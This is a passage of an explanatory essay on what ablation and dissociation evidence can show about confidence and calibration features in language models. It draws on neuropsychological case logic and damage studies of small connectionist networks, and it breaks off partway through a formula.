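# What dissociation evidence can and cannot show about self-knowledge circuits in neural networks

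## Dissociation, ablation and the measurement of self-knowledge

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability and leaves another intact. Neurologists and psychologists have long used dissociations in patients to work out which abilities depend on the same machinery. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can cause the damage themselves, by disabling one part of a language model, and then compare the model's behaviour before and after. Some of this work concerns self-knowledge in a narrow sense, namely whether a model's confidence in an answer matches the answer's chance of being right.

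In a hypothetical experiment, a language model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 700 right. It also gives a probability that each answer is correct. These probabilities are good, with a calibration error, which measures how far confidence strays from actual success rates, of 0.05. Researchers then ablate one internal signal, feature F, by cancelling its activity and leaving the rest of the network alone. The model still gets 70% right, but its calibration error rises to 0.20.

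F may belong to a mechanism that the model uses to judge its answers, and this mechanism may be separate from the one that produces them. But the two numbers alone don't establish this. The conclusion also depends partly on what F is, what the researchers put in its place, which of several quantities they recorded as confidence, and how strictly "separate" is meant.

### The parts of a transformer

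Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a 2020 model), each with two blocks. The attention block carries information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately.

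*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every block takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

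Each layer adds its output to a running sum, where it stays until a later layer cancels it, so a change at layer 10 alters the input to every layer after it. An ablation is therefore never quite local, because removing one contribution also changes what dozens of later blocks compute.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to something a person can describe, such as a mention of Paris or, in the invented example, doubt about an answer. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, the real study closest to the feature-F example, apply SAEs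 to the model Llama-3.1-8B. There the SAE turns a residual-stream vector x of 4,096 numbers into a vector z of 32,768 feature strengths, most of them zero, and then back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The W terms are learned weight matrices, the b terms are learned constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its approximation while keeping the number of active features low. To suppress a feature, Patel and colleagues encode x, set that feature's entry to zero, decode, and add the new approximation minus the old one to x. For feature F, with strength z_F and direction d_F, this replaces x with x − z_F d_F and leaves anything the SAE failed to capture unchanged.

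### What takes the place of the missing activity

Every ablation replaces a component's normal value with another. Zero-ablation uses zero, which is simple but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, arbitrary. If a component's output is usually near 5, zero is an extreme value rather than an "off" position. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zero-ablation typically puts a network in states outside the range produced in training, unless training included randomly dropping layers. Worse calibration after such an ablation may therefore come from the unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of F's signal. SAE features are a partial exception because each is inactive on most inputs, so zero is a common value for it.

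Mean-ablation replaces the activity with its average over many inputs, which deletes whatever varies between inputs and keeps whatever is constant. Suppose F ranges from 0 to 6 over the 1,000 questions and averages 2. Held at 2, F still makes its usual overall contribution but no longer distinguishes one question from another. The average is not a neutral state, though. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares this to word vectors, where averaging "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". Similarly, holding F at its mean removes one source of information about the particular question rather than giving the model middling confidence.

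In activation patching, the replacement values come from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activity, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite the activity of one part with the saved values. If the output moves towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the researchers instead saved the activity from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would pick out parts that handle the language.

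Patching activity from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and patching normal activity into an altered run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, altering A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not repair it when B is also altered. Researchers could take the value of feature F from a question on which the model is unsure and insert it into a run on an easy question. If confidence fell and the answer stayed the same, that would be evidence that the value of F carries confidence, which is more than deletion can establish.

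*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) collects evidence that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the reference inputs that supply it, and the measure of success, and that papers often do not state these choices. A statement such as "ablating F raises calibration error by 0.15" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

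Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, so it can stay the same even when ablation changes which questions the model gets right. For example, a model that scores 70% before ablation still scores 70% afterward if it loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Since few answers share exactly the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took over from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, is

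$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\big|$$

where N is the number of answers, |B_m| the number in bin m, acc(B_m) the accuracy within that bin and conf(B_m) the mean confidence there. In words, it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size. The model in the invented example might look like this before the ablation:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
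|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.60 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, but this figure depends on the bins. With all 1,000 answers in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.01. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about this sensitivity and about statistical bias in the estimate. They also point out that a model that reports 0.7 for every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

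Such a model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If every answer in the table has its bin's mean confidence, the AUROC is 0.87. Psychologists who study confidence in people often use meta-d′, which also accounts for performance on the task itself.

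The rise in F's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.20 has at least two possible explanations. In the first, ablation raises all confidences, from 0.30 to 0.75, from 0.60 to 0.90 and from 0.90 to 0.96. Mean confidence is now 0.90 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20, but the ranking of the answers by confidence is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.87. In the second, the ablated model assigns 0.50 to half of its answers and 0.90 to the other half, and 70% are correct in each half. The ECE is again 0.20, but the AUROC drops to 0.50. The first model keeps all its information about which answers are likely to be wrong, so a simple rescaling of its confidences would repair it, whereas the second has lost that information. Readers of a paper that reports only calibration error cannot tell which of the two happened.

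### What counts as confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities. One is the answer-token probability, which the model already computes to produce an answer. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens and usually correct for length. A related quantity is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are over the possible answers. For probabilities p_i, it equals −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely.

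Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, here to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. A successful probe is evidence that the activity contains information about correctness. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because the researchers added the probe and it isn't part of the model.

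Finally, a model can state its confidence in words or numbers, for example "I am 80% sure". This statement is a response to a question about the model's answer, and the model generates it token by token like any other text.

The three can diverge in the same model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe's estimates with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts by a model trained to predict world events. The two discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. The model's stated confidence ranked forecasts reasonably well but was on the wrong scale, much like that of the first version of the damaged model above.

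Even a single quantity can change with how researchers read it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read off its token probability. The mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average AUROC of the token probabilities also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. On average, stated confidence was therefore the better signal when token probability was read after the bare question, but the worse one when it was read after the original prompt.

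In the feature-F example, confidence means answer-token probability. An ablation that disrupts this probability might leave stated confidence unchanged, and the reverse could also happen. Probes can also mislead because they learn from normal activity. If an ablation makes the activity abnormal, a probe's output may be wrong even though the model still handles confidence correctly.

### Single and double dissociation

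A single dissociation is damage that impairs one task and spares another. The ablation of F produces one, with confidence impaired and answering spared.

In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs task A more than task B, and another impairs B more than A. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term in 1955 in a discussion of patients with brain lesions, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

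The opposite pattern, in which damage that impairs one ability also impairs the other, is an association.

Teuber wanted the second case because a single dissociation may show only that one ability is more easily damaged than the other. If a lesion impairs visual discrimination but spares touch, vision may simply be more vulnerable. The same worry applies to F. Even a small disturbance changes a model's confidence, but its answer changes only when another option becomes more probable than the leading one. A slight, general disruption could therefore shift many confidences and hardly any answers.

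The reverse case would be a second feature, G, whose ablation cuts accuracy from 70% to 50% while calibration error stays at 0.05. This is a demanding requirement because confidence would have to fall along with accuracy. Since confidence is about the answers, answering and judging confidence are not independent in the way that sight and touch are. Separate rules govern what researchers may infer from either pattern in patients.

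### What "a separate mechanism" may mean

This description could refer to at least four claims. The most modest is a *selective effect*, meaning that the intervention changes confidence more than it changes answers. The result for F directly supports this claim for one model, one set of questions and one replacement value. However, a rise of 0.15 in calibration error and a change of zero percentage points in accuracy are not on a common scale, so comparing them requires some reference point. Patel and colleagues provide one by suppressing random active features, as many in each layer as in their main experiment, and comparing the effects. If intervening on random features often had the same effect as intervening on F, the selectivity would be a property of damage in general rather than of F in particular.

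The claim that a model has a *separate component* for confidence means that some part of it serves confidence and does not serve answering. This takes more evidence, because a part that is unused in one test may be used in another. Davies separates two questions that Teuber's work raised about the brain: whether a function depends on a given area and not on others, and whether that area serves only that function. Ablating F on 1,000 factual questions gives little evidence about whether F has other functions, since it might matter for arithmetic or for harder questions. Patel and colleagues caution that their own "pure" uncertainty features may also track the difficulty or subject of a question.

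An SAE feature also may not be part of the model at all. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same model and looked for one-to-one matches with the features of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens of training and 29% after 50 million. Yet SAEs trained on far less data than the reference often reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well. A researcher who finds F with one SAE should check that it appears in another before calling it a component.

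The claim of a *separate process* is that the model computes confidence by different operations from those that select the answer. This goes further than showing that a part is dedicated to confidence, because such a part may not compute confidence in a distinct way. F could simply scale the probabilities that the answering computation has already produced, as a radio's volume control scales a signal produced elsewhere in the set. To support the claim of a separate process, researchers have to find out what confidence is computed from. The four claims are in order of the evidence they need, but the later ones do not always entail the earlier. For example, two distinct computations could run on the same neurons, which would make them separate processes without separate components.

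The main rival here is a first-order account, on which confidence is a by-product of answering and involves only computation about the question and its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) explicitly leave this possibility open in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their results do count against its simplest form, in which stated confidence merely copies the answer-token probability. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, recorded the answer-token probability, and asked for a confidence rating in a separate run. The rating improved predictions of whether a model would later decline to answer the same question, beyond what the answer-token probability predicted, although it was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But the separate run included the question and the model's answer again, so first-order computation about whether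 the two fit together could have produced the extra information.

*Self-monitoring* is the strongest claim. It requires a second-order process, one that represents something about the model's own first-order states, such as that its recall produced two candidates of nearly equal strength. A separate process need not do this. A model could estimate its chance of success from how rare the names in a question are, or from the fact that it tends to get questions about minor chess tournaments wrong. Such an estimate might be well calibrated, and F might be essential to it, but it would be about the question rather than the model's own state. Evidence for self-monitoring has to distinguish between these two kinds of estimate.

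Kumaran and colleagues partly do this. When they modelled decisions to decline, they included the difficulty of each question (GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs), a score for how easily a search could retrieve relevant text, and ten numbers summarising the question's content. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternatives. They also took a direction that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added it to the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model declined less often when they raised confidence and more often when they lowered it. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal influences behaviour and is more than a summary of the question. It is weaker evidence for self-monitoring, because the strength of support for an answer is itself a first-order state, and a threshold on that state would produce much the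 same behaviour. A more direct test for feature F would keep the question's wording fixed, use patching to weaken the model's recall of the answer, and check whether F changes with the recall.

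## What dissociations in brain-damaged patients can establish

Cognitive neuropsychologists test theories of the normal mind against the abilities that patients lose and keep after brain injury. They have argued for decades about what a dissociation proves, and most of their arguments also apply to feature F.

A standard example is HM, a patient whose surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain. As Davies recounts, HM could afterwards repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so short-term memory was intact, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The argument from such a case to separate mechanisms has four steps:

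1. The patient fails at task A (storing new events) and performs task B (repeating digits) normally.
2. The damage has therefore removed or weakened something that A needs.
3. B is normal without it, so B does not need it.
4. A therefore depends on a mechanism separate from the one that B depends on.

The conclusion goes too far even if B can do without the damaged part, because A may need everything that B needs and something more. For example, the leading theory of memory in the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. If so, HM's surgeons could have removed something that only long-term memory needs and left short-term memory working. Similarly, a model might need its whole answering computation, plus one further stage, to judge its confidence in an answer. Ablating that stage would spare the answers, even though the stage would need them as input.

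### When one task needs more of a shared resource

The third step has a different weakness. B may also need the damaged part, but what remains of that part may be enough for B. The psychologist Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book is the main source for the rules in this field, gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that people have separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact, where a resource is a component's working capacity. Damage reduces that capacity, and performance never improves as it shrinks.

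Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same resource, and each is scored as a percentage of normal performance. A needs all of the resource, so its score equals the percentage that remains. B needs only half, so its score stays at 100 until half of the resource is gone and then falls in proportion to what remains. The last column of the table shows a different version of B, whose score also stays at 100 until half is gone but then falls faster, reaching zero when a quarter of the resource is left.

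| Resource left | Task A | Task B, gradual decline | Task B, sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 30% | 30 | 60 | 20 |

A patient who retains 75% of the resource scores 75 on task A and 100 on task B. This is a single dissociation, even though no part of the system is used only for A.

Calibration could be task A and answering task B. The shared resource might be how precisely a model represents the support for each candidate answer. To name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the model only needs to represent more support for Canberra than for Sydney, but a well-calibrated probability depends on how much more. On this account, ablating F mildly damages something that both tasks use, and the result of the ablation gives no reason to reject the account.

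If B declines gradually, as in the third column, its score never falls below A's, however severe the damage. A patient who does well on A and badly on B would therefore be evidence against this account.

### What a second patient adds

KF was such a patient for memory. After a severe head injury that damaged the left parietal lobe, KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits but learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. This normal learning should not be possible if information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, who described the case to him, that it was "theoretically impossible". The case led psychologists towards theories with a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material. Together HM and KF form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone could explain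 both cases only if long-term memory tasks were harder than short-term memory tasks for HM but easier for KF.

Two patients can still show opposite dissociations on tasks that share one resource if the tasks' performance curves cross. With the sudden collapse in the last column, a patient with 75% of the resource does better on B (100) than on A (75), while a patient with 30% does better on A (30) than on B (20). Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, construct a similar pair of hypothetical patients, who have lost 25% and 70% of one resource. They add that straight-line curves like A's are fairly rare in research on attention and performance. Scores on well-practised tasks commonly stay near their maximum until much of the capacity is gone, then drop sharply.

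Comparing the two patients reveals the artefact, because the less damaged one scores higher on both tasks. Shallice therefore asks for a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on one of the two tasks. If damage never improves performance, a single resource cannot produce this crossover, because the patient with more of the resource would do at least as well on both tasks.

Shallice also grades each patient's dissociation. In a classical dissociation, the patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient is impaired on both, but much more on one. In a trend dissociation, the weakest grade, the patient is impaired on both, but only somewhat more on one. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge*, a case study of a patient called AA, applies the classical and strong definitions. The ablation of F would count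 as classical, since accuracy stays at 70%.

Davies points out that even two opposite classical dissociations may lack a crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 90. One patient scores 88 on task A and 100 on task B, and another scores 91 on A and 40 on B. These are opposite classical dissociations, but the three-point difference on A could be measurement error. If the patients' true scores on A are equal, they differ only on B, and a single resource can explain that difference.

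### Calibration can improve with damage

The crossover test assumes that damage never improves performance. For calibration error this is a poor assumption, because damage can move both confidence and accuracy, and the two may end up closer together. Take a model in which confidence is too high throughout or too low throughout, so that its calibration error is simply the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Let a single resource govern both:

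| Resource left | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Accuracy and confidence never rise as the resource falls. Yet mild damage worsens calibration but leaves answering intact, while severe damage worsens answering and returns calibration error to its normal value. Two degrees of damage to a single resource can therefore produce the same results, including the crossover, as those imagined earlier for the ablations of F and G. AUROC is less vulnerable to this problem because it ignores the overall level of confidence.

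Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. A single process cannot produce this pattern if performance on each task only rises or only falls as the process's output increases, because performance on the two tasks would then always change in the same direction or always in opposite directions. Researchers can look for such patterns with state-trace analysis, which plots two measures against each other over many conditions.

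Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, accept this result but correct Dunn and Kirsner's further claim that a reversed association requires two processes that vary independently. In their counterexample, a task score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, so two processes can produce a reversed association even when one determines the other. The calibration table works the same way, because accuracy and confidence both depend on the resource. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process if both tasks are known to improve as the process becomes more efficient. This condition is plausible for accuracy, but researchers would have to show that it holds for calibration error.

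### What has to be true of the patients

The argument also depends on assumptions about the people. Alfonso Caramazza set out four of them in the 1980s. Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, lists them as fractionation, modularity, transparency and universality, and judges them still defensible. Modularity means that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, and fractionation means that damage can impair some of them and spare others. Universality means that all normal people have the same components in the same arrangement. Without this assumption, HM and KF might have had differently organised memories before their injuries, and their cases could not be combined.

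Transparency, which Coltheart also calls subtractivity, means that damage can remove or weaken components but not create new ones. Patients may still find ways round a deficit, but only with components they already had. Critics object that the brain reorganises after injury. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, reply that a change in the brain need not be a change in the cognitive system. Patients with damage to a left-hemisphere area important for recognising written words often show more activity than usual in the matching area on the right. The old function may have moved there, or the patients may be relying on a weaker reading route that everyone has. Neither possibility involves a new kind of component. Some of the extra activity may be harmful, since in one study of patients with language impairments, magnetic stimulation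 that disrupted active right-hemisphere areas improved speech. Brain reorganisation is therefore not enough to refute transparency, but a particular patient's cognitive system may still have reorganised.

Ablation experiments do better on both counts. Researchers compare the ablated network with the same network intact, so they need to assume universality only when they generalise to other networks. The weights also stay fixed during the test, which rules out relearning, although later layers still respond to the altered input.

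Goldberg (1995) argues against universality in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*. He compares people's abilities before injury to a landscape of peaks and valleys, and a general injury to a flood that covers the valleys and leaves the peaks dry. He gives his own vocabulary as an example. A native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult, he loses English words for household utensils when he is tired, but keeps abstract English terms. In Russian the pattern is roughly the reverse. He never learned the names of many flowers and fishes in either language. If he had a stroke, an examiner could mistake all of this for effects of the lesion. Comparing tests from before and after the injury would show what the lesion changed, but neurologists seldom have the earlier results, whereas researchers who ablate a network can always test it beforehand.

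### Rare cases and chance

Goldberg also objects to how cases are selected. Striking dissociations are rare, and researchers find them by passing over many patients whose abilities decline together. Any big group will include a few people with large differences between their abilities, even if nothing unusual has happened to anyone. Juola and Plunkett make a similar point about artificial networks in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, where they attribute apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve.

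How surprising a difference is depends on how closely the two scores usually go together. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average and their correlation is r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 - 2r}$$

Bates and colleagues tested Italian patients with suspected language deficits. Scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84, so the difference between a patient's two standardized scores has a standard deviation of 0.57. Scores for repeating and understanding sentences correlated at 0.35, which gives a standard deviation of 1.14 for the difference. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 3% of patients would have a difference of at least 1.2 on the naming tests, compared with 29% on the sentence tests.

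Fixed cut-offs ignore the correlation between scores. Bates and colleagues first counted a patient as dissociated only if one score, for naming objects or naming actions, was at least one standard deviation above the average and the other at least one below. If the two abilities were unrelated, they would have expected nine or ten such cases among 157 patients, but they found none. They then allowed for the correlation, and required only that a patient's scores lie on opposite sides of the average and be among the most unusual 10% of combinations. Seven patients qualified, when about eight were expected. That count alone needs no special explanation, although neuropsychologists have often reported that the two abilities dissociate.

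In single-case studies, a patient conventionally shows a classical dissociation if one score is below the normal range and the other is within it. A patient can meet this standard with a trivial difference by scoring just below the cutoff on one test and just above it on the other. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore also required the difference between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the differences found in healthy people. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) tested both standards on simulated patients with equal deficits on the two tasks. The conventional standard very often produced false dissociations, while the stricter one had an acceptable error rate. In further simulations by Crawford and Garthwaite (*Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, 2006), the rate of false dissociations, classical or strong, reached 55.1% under the conventional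 criteria in the worst condition. Patients with true strong dissociations also tended to be classified as classical, so Crawford and Garthwaite questioned whether the distinction is useful in practice.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and argues that only the significant difference between tasks is logically necessary. That seems right, because whether a score falls inside the normal range depends on where researchers draw the line and how precise the test is. The corresponding mistake with feature F would be to conclude that the two effects differ because the rise in calibration error is significant and the fall in accuracy is not.

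Caramazza's remedy for variation between patients was to study each one individually, because no two injuries are alike and an average over different injuries describes no actual patient. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, considers group studies and case series important for testing whether conclusions from one person hold for others. Researchers can combine both approaches in a network, since they can repeat exactly the same damage on thousands of questions. Selection remains a problem, however. Someone who searches 32,768 SAE features for the one that most disturbs confidence while sparing answers will find a top candidate even if the differences are noise, so they need to test it again on questions not used in the search.

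### The dispute over the inference

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) argues that even a real crossover, supported by sound statistics, does not show that two tasks use separate systems. The tasks might share almost all of their mechanism, with each also relying on one tiny part of its own. Damage to one of these parts in one patient and to the other in a second patient would produce an extreme double dissociation. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people digest both foods with the same system.

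Two tasks can dissociate even if neither uses a part of the system that the other doesn't. In another of Chater's examples, one athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other's event because the two events press on different parts of the hand, although both use the whole motor system. Back-up strategies can also produce a dissociation. People normally use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, whereas a person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit.

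Shallice himself gave an example of a double dissociation without separate components. Two patients with blind spots in different places form a double dissociation, since each sees where the other does not, but the cells for neighbouring parts of the visual field belong to one continuous system.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asks more generally which mental architectures patient data could ever tell apart. He treats an architecture as a diagram of pathways from inputs to outputs. Damage deletes parts of the diagram, and a patient loses any ability whose pathway is missing a part. He assumes that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up in some patient, but researchers can never be sure they have seen them all. He therefore defines success as eventually settling on the right diagram and keeping to it, even if researchers don't know when they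 have done so.

One of his diagrams has two inputs and two outputs that all connect through a central hub. The inputs could be heard and written words, and the outputs speech and handwriting. The four abilities are then repeating a word, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. Damage to the link from hearing removes repetition and dictation together, damage to the link to handwriting removes dictation and copying together, and damage to the hub removes all four. If the diagram is right, no patient can lose dictation alone. A patient who did would refute the hub and support a diagram in which dictation has its own pathway. Researchers can start with the diagram that permits the fewest patterns and move to a more permissive one when a patient shows a pattern it rules out. Some uncertainty always remains because different diagrams can permit the same patterns, as a single hub and two hubs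 in a row do.

This success depends on damage being all or nothing. If a damaged hub can keep working at reduced capacity, and dictation demands the most of it, slight damage to the hub will remove dictation alone, so the patient no longer refutes the hub. Without prior knowledge of which abilities demand most of which components, Glymour calls the identification of modular structure from patterns of deficits "hopeless". On his analysis, a double dissociation still supports the existence of at least two distinct modules, one used in A and one used in B. But both tasks may use both modules, with A relying more on the first and B more on the second. The dissociation therefore does not establish a separate component in the sense used for feature F, which would have to be idle in the other task.

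Davies replies to the critics that neuropsychologists never had a rule that leads with certainty from double dissociation to separate modules. No evidence in any science entails a theory that explains it. Neuropsychologists infer to the best explanation, choosing the available theory that best accounts for all the evidence. Patient data only need to shift the balance of support between rival theories, as KF's data did, rather than meet Glymour's demand that they identify the true architecture.

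The reply succeeds against the complaint that the inference is logically invalid. Chater's examples show that double dissociation is not a general way to discover structure, but Davies does not claim that it is. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can count heavily against a whole class of theories if none of them can reproduce it. He cites patients who read familiar words well but struggle with invented ones, a pattern that challenges some network models of reading. Goldberg likewise accepts that one case matters when the prevailing theory rules it out. All three can therefore agree about why KF was important. The broader dispute continues. *The modular mind and psychiatry*, a 2025 review, still treats dissociations as support for mental modules, while *Systemic neuropsychology*, from 2026, explains them by changes in control and compensation within distributed systems.

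Glymour's point about demands still holds after Davies's reply. Even with inference to the best explanation, we cannot use a result to choose between two theories that both predict it. The case of KF changed opinion because the leading theory ruled it out. But the result of ablating F is what we would expect if confidence and answering shared a resource and confidence demanded more of it, so researchers would need independent evidence about those demands. As Chater's examples illustrate, even a clean crossover may come from one tiny part or from a difference in emphasis, so it does not show that most of the machinery for confidence is separate from the machinery for answering.

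Neurologists can rarely measure how much of a resource each task needs, because they can't vary the severity of a patient's injury. With a network, researchers can cancel F by a tenth, then by two tenths, and so on, measuring performance on both tasks at each step. They can then apply a general disturbance in equally fine steps and compare the two kinds of damage at points where they reduce accuracy by the same amount. If confidence is much worse under the cancellation of F at every such point, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

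## Damage to artificial networks whose structure is known

Researchers can check an inference from a double dissociation against the true architecture of a simulated network, which they can't do with a patient's mind. They build the network with or without separate parts for two tasks, damage as many copies as they like and look for dissociations. If a network without separate parts produces a double dissociation, inferring separate mechanisms from it is a false positive, and researchers can count how often this happens.

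The count is somewhat uncertain because researchers know how they wired the network, but not what each unit learned to do in training. A network that starts out uniform may develop specialised parts. Bullinaria and Chater (1993) point out in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* that a double dissociation in a large trained network could be a false alarm or a correct sign of structure that nobody designed.

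### Rules, exceptions and the size of the network

Bullinaria and Chater trained small networks with one layer each of input, hidden and output units. A typical one had 16 hidden units and learned to copy strings of eight binary digits, but if the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, it had to flip the last three, so that 11110010 became 11110101. This exception covered 32 of the 256 possible strings. The task is a toy version of reading aloud, where most words follow general rules and some, such as "pint", do not. All strings passed through the same hidden units, with no separate route for exceptions.

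The table shows some of the strongest dissociations that Bullinaria and Chater found when they damaged this network.

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
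| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a double dissociation between single connections. Bullinaria and Chater think a few units and connections in such a small network strongly influence the output without performing any identifiable function, so they don't conclude that one connection handles exceptions and the other handles rules.

They also looked for dissociations in networks with random weights, which can't have mechanisms for anything. Such a network should get half the digits wrong on both kinds of string. In 85 of 10,000 cases, a standard statistical test gave the difference in errors between rule strings and exceptions a probability below 1 in 10,000. One such case would have been expected. This is probably because a network tends to make the same errors on similar strings, whereas the test treats every error as independent. The same problem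 could affect the 1,000 questions in the feature-F experiment if many of them are about closely related facts.

The double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reviews the fuller study that he and Chater published in 1995. They removed random hidden units or connections, scaled down all the weights, or added noise to them. In small networks, damage could impair rules more than exceptions, or the reverse. As network size increased, the cases of greater damage to rules disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which exceptions were more fragile.

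To explain this, Bullinaria looks at the total input to each output unit. For output unit i and input string P, this total is

$$Sum_i(P) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,h_j(P)$$

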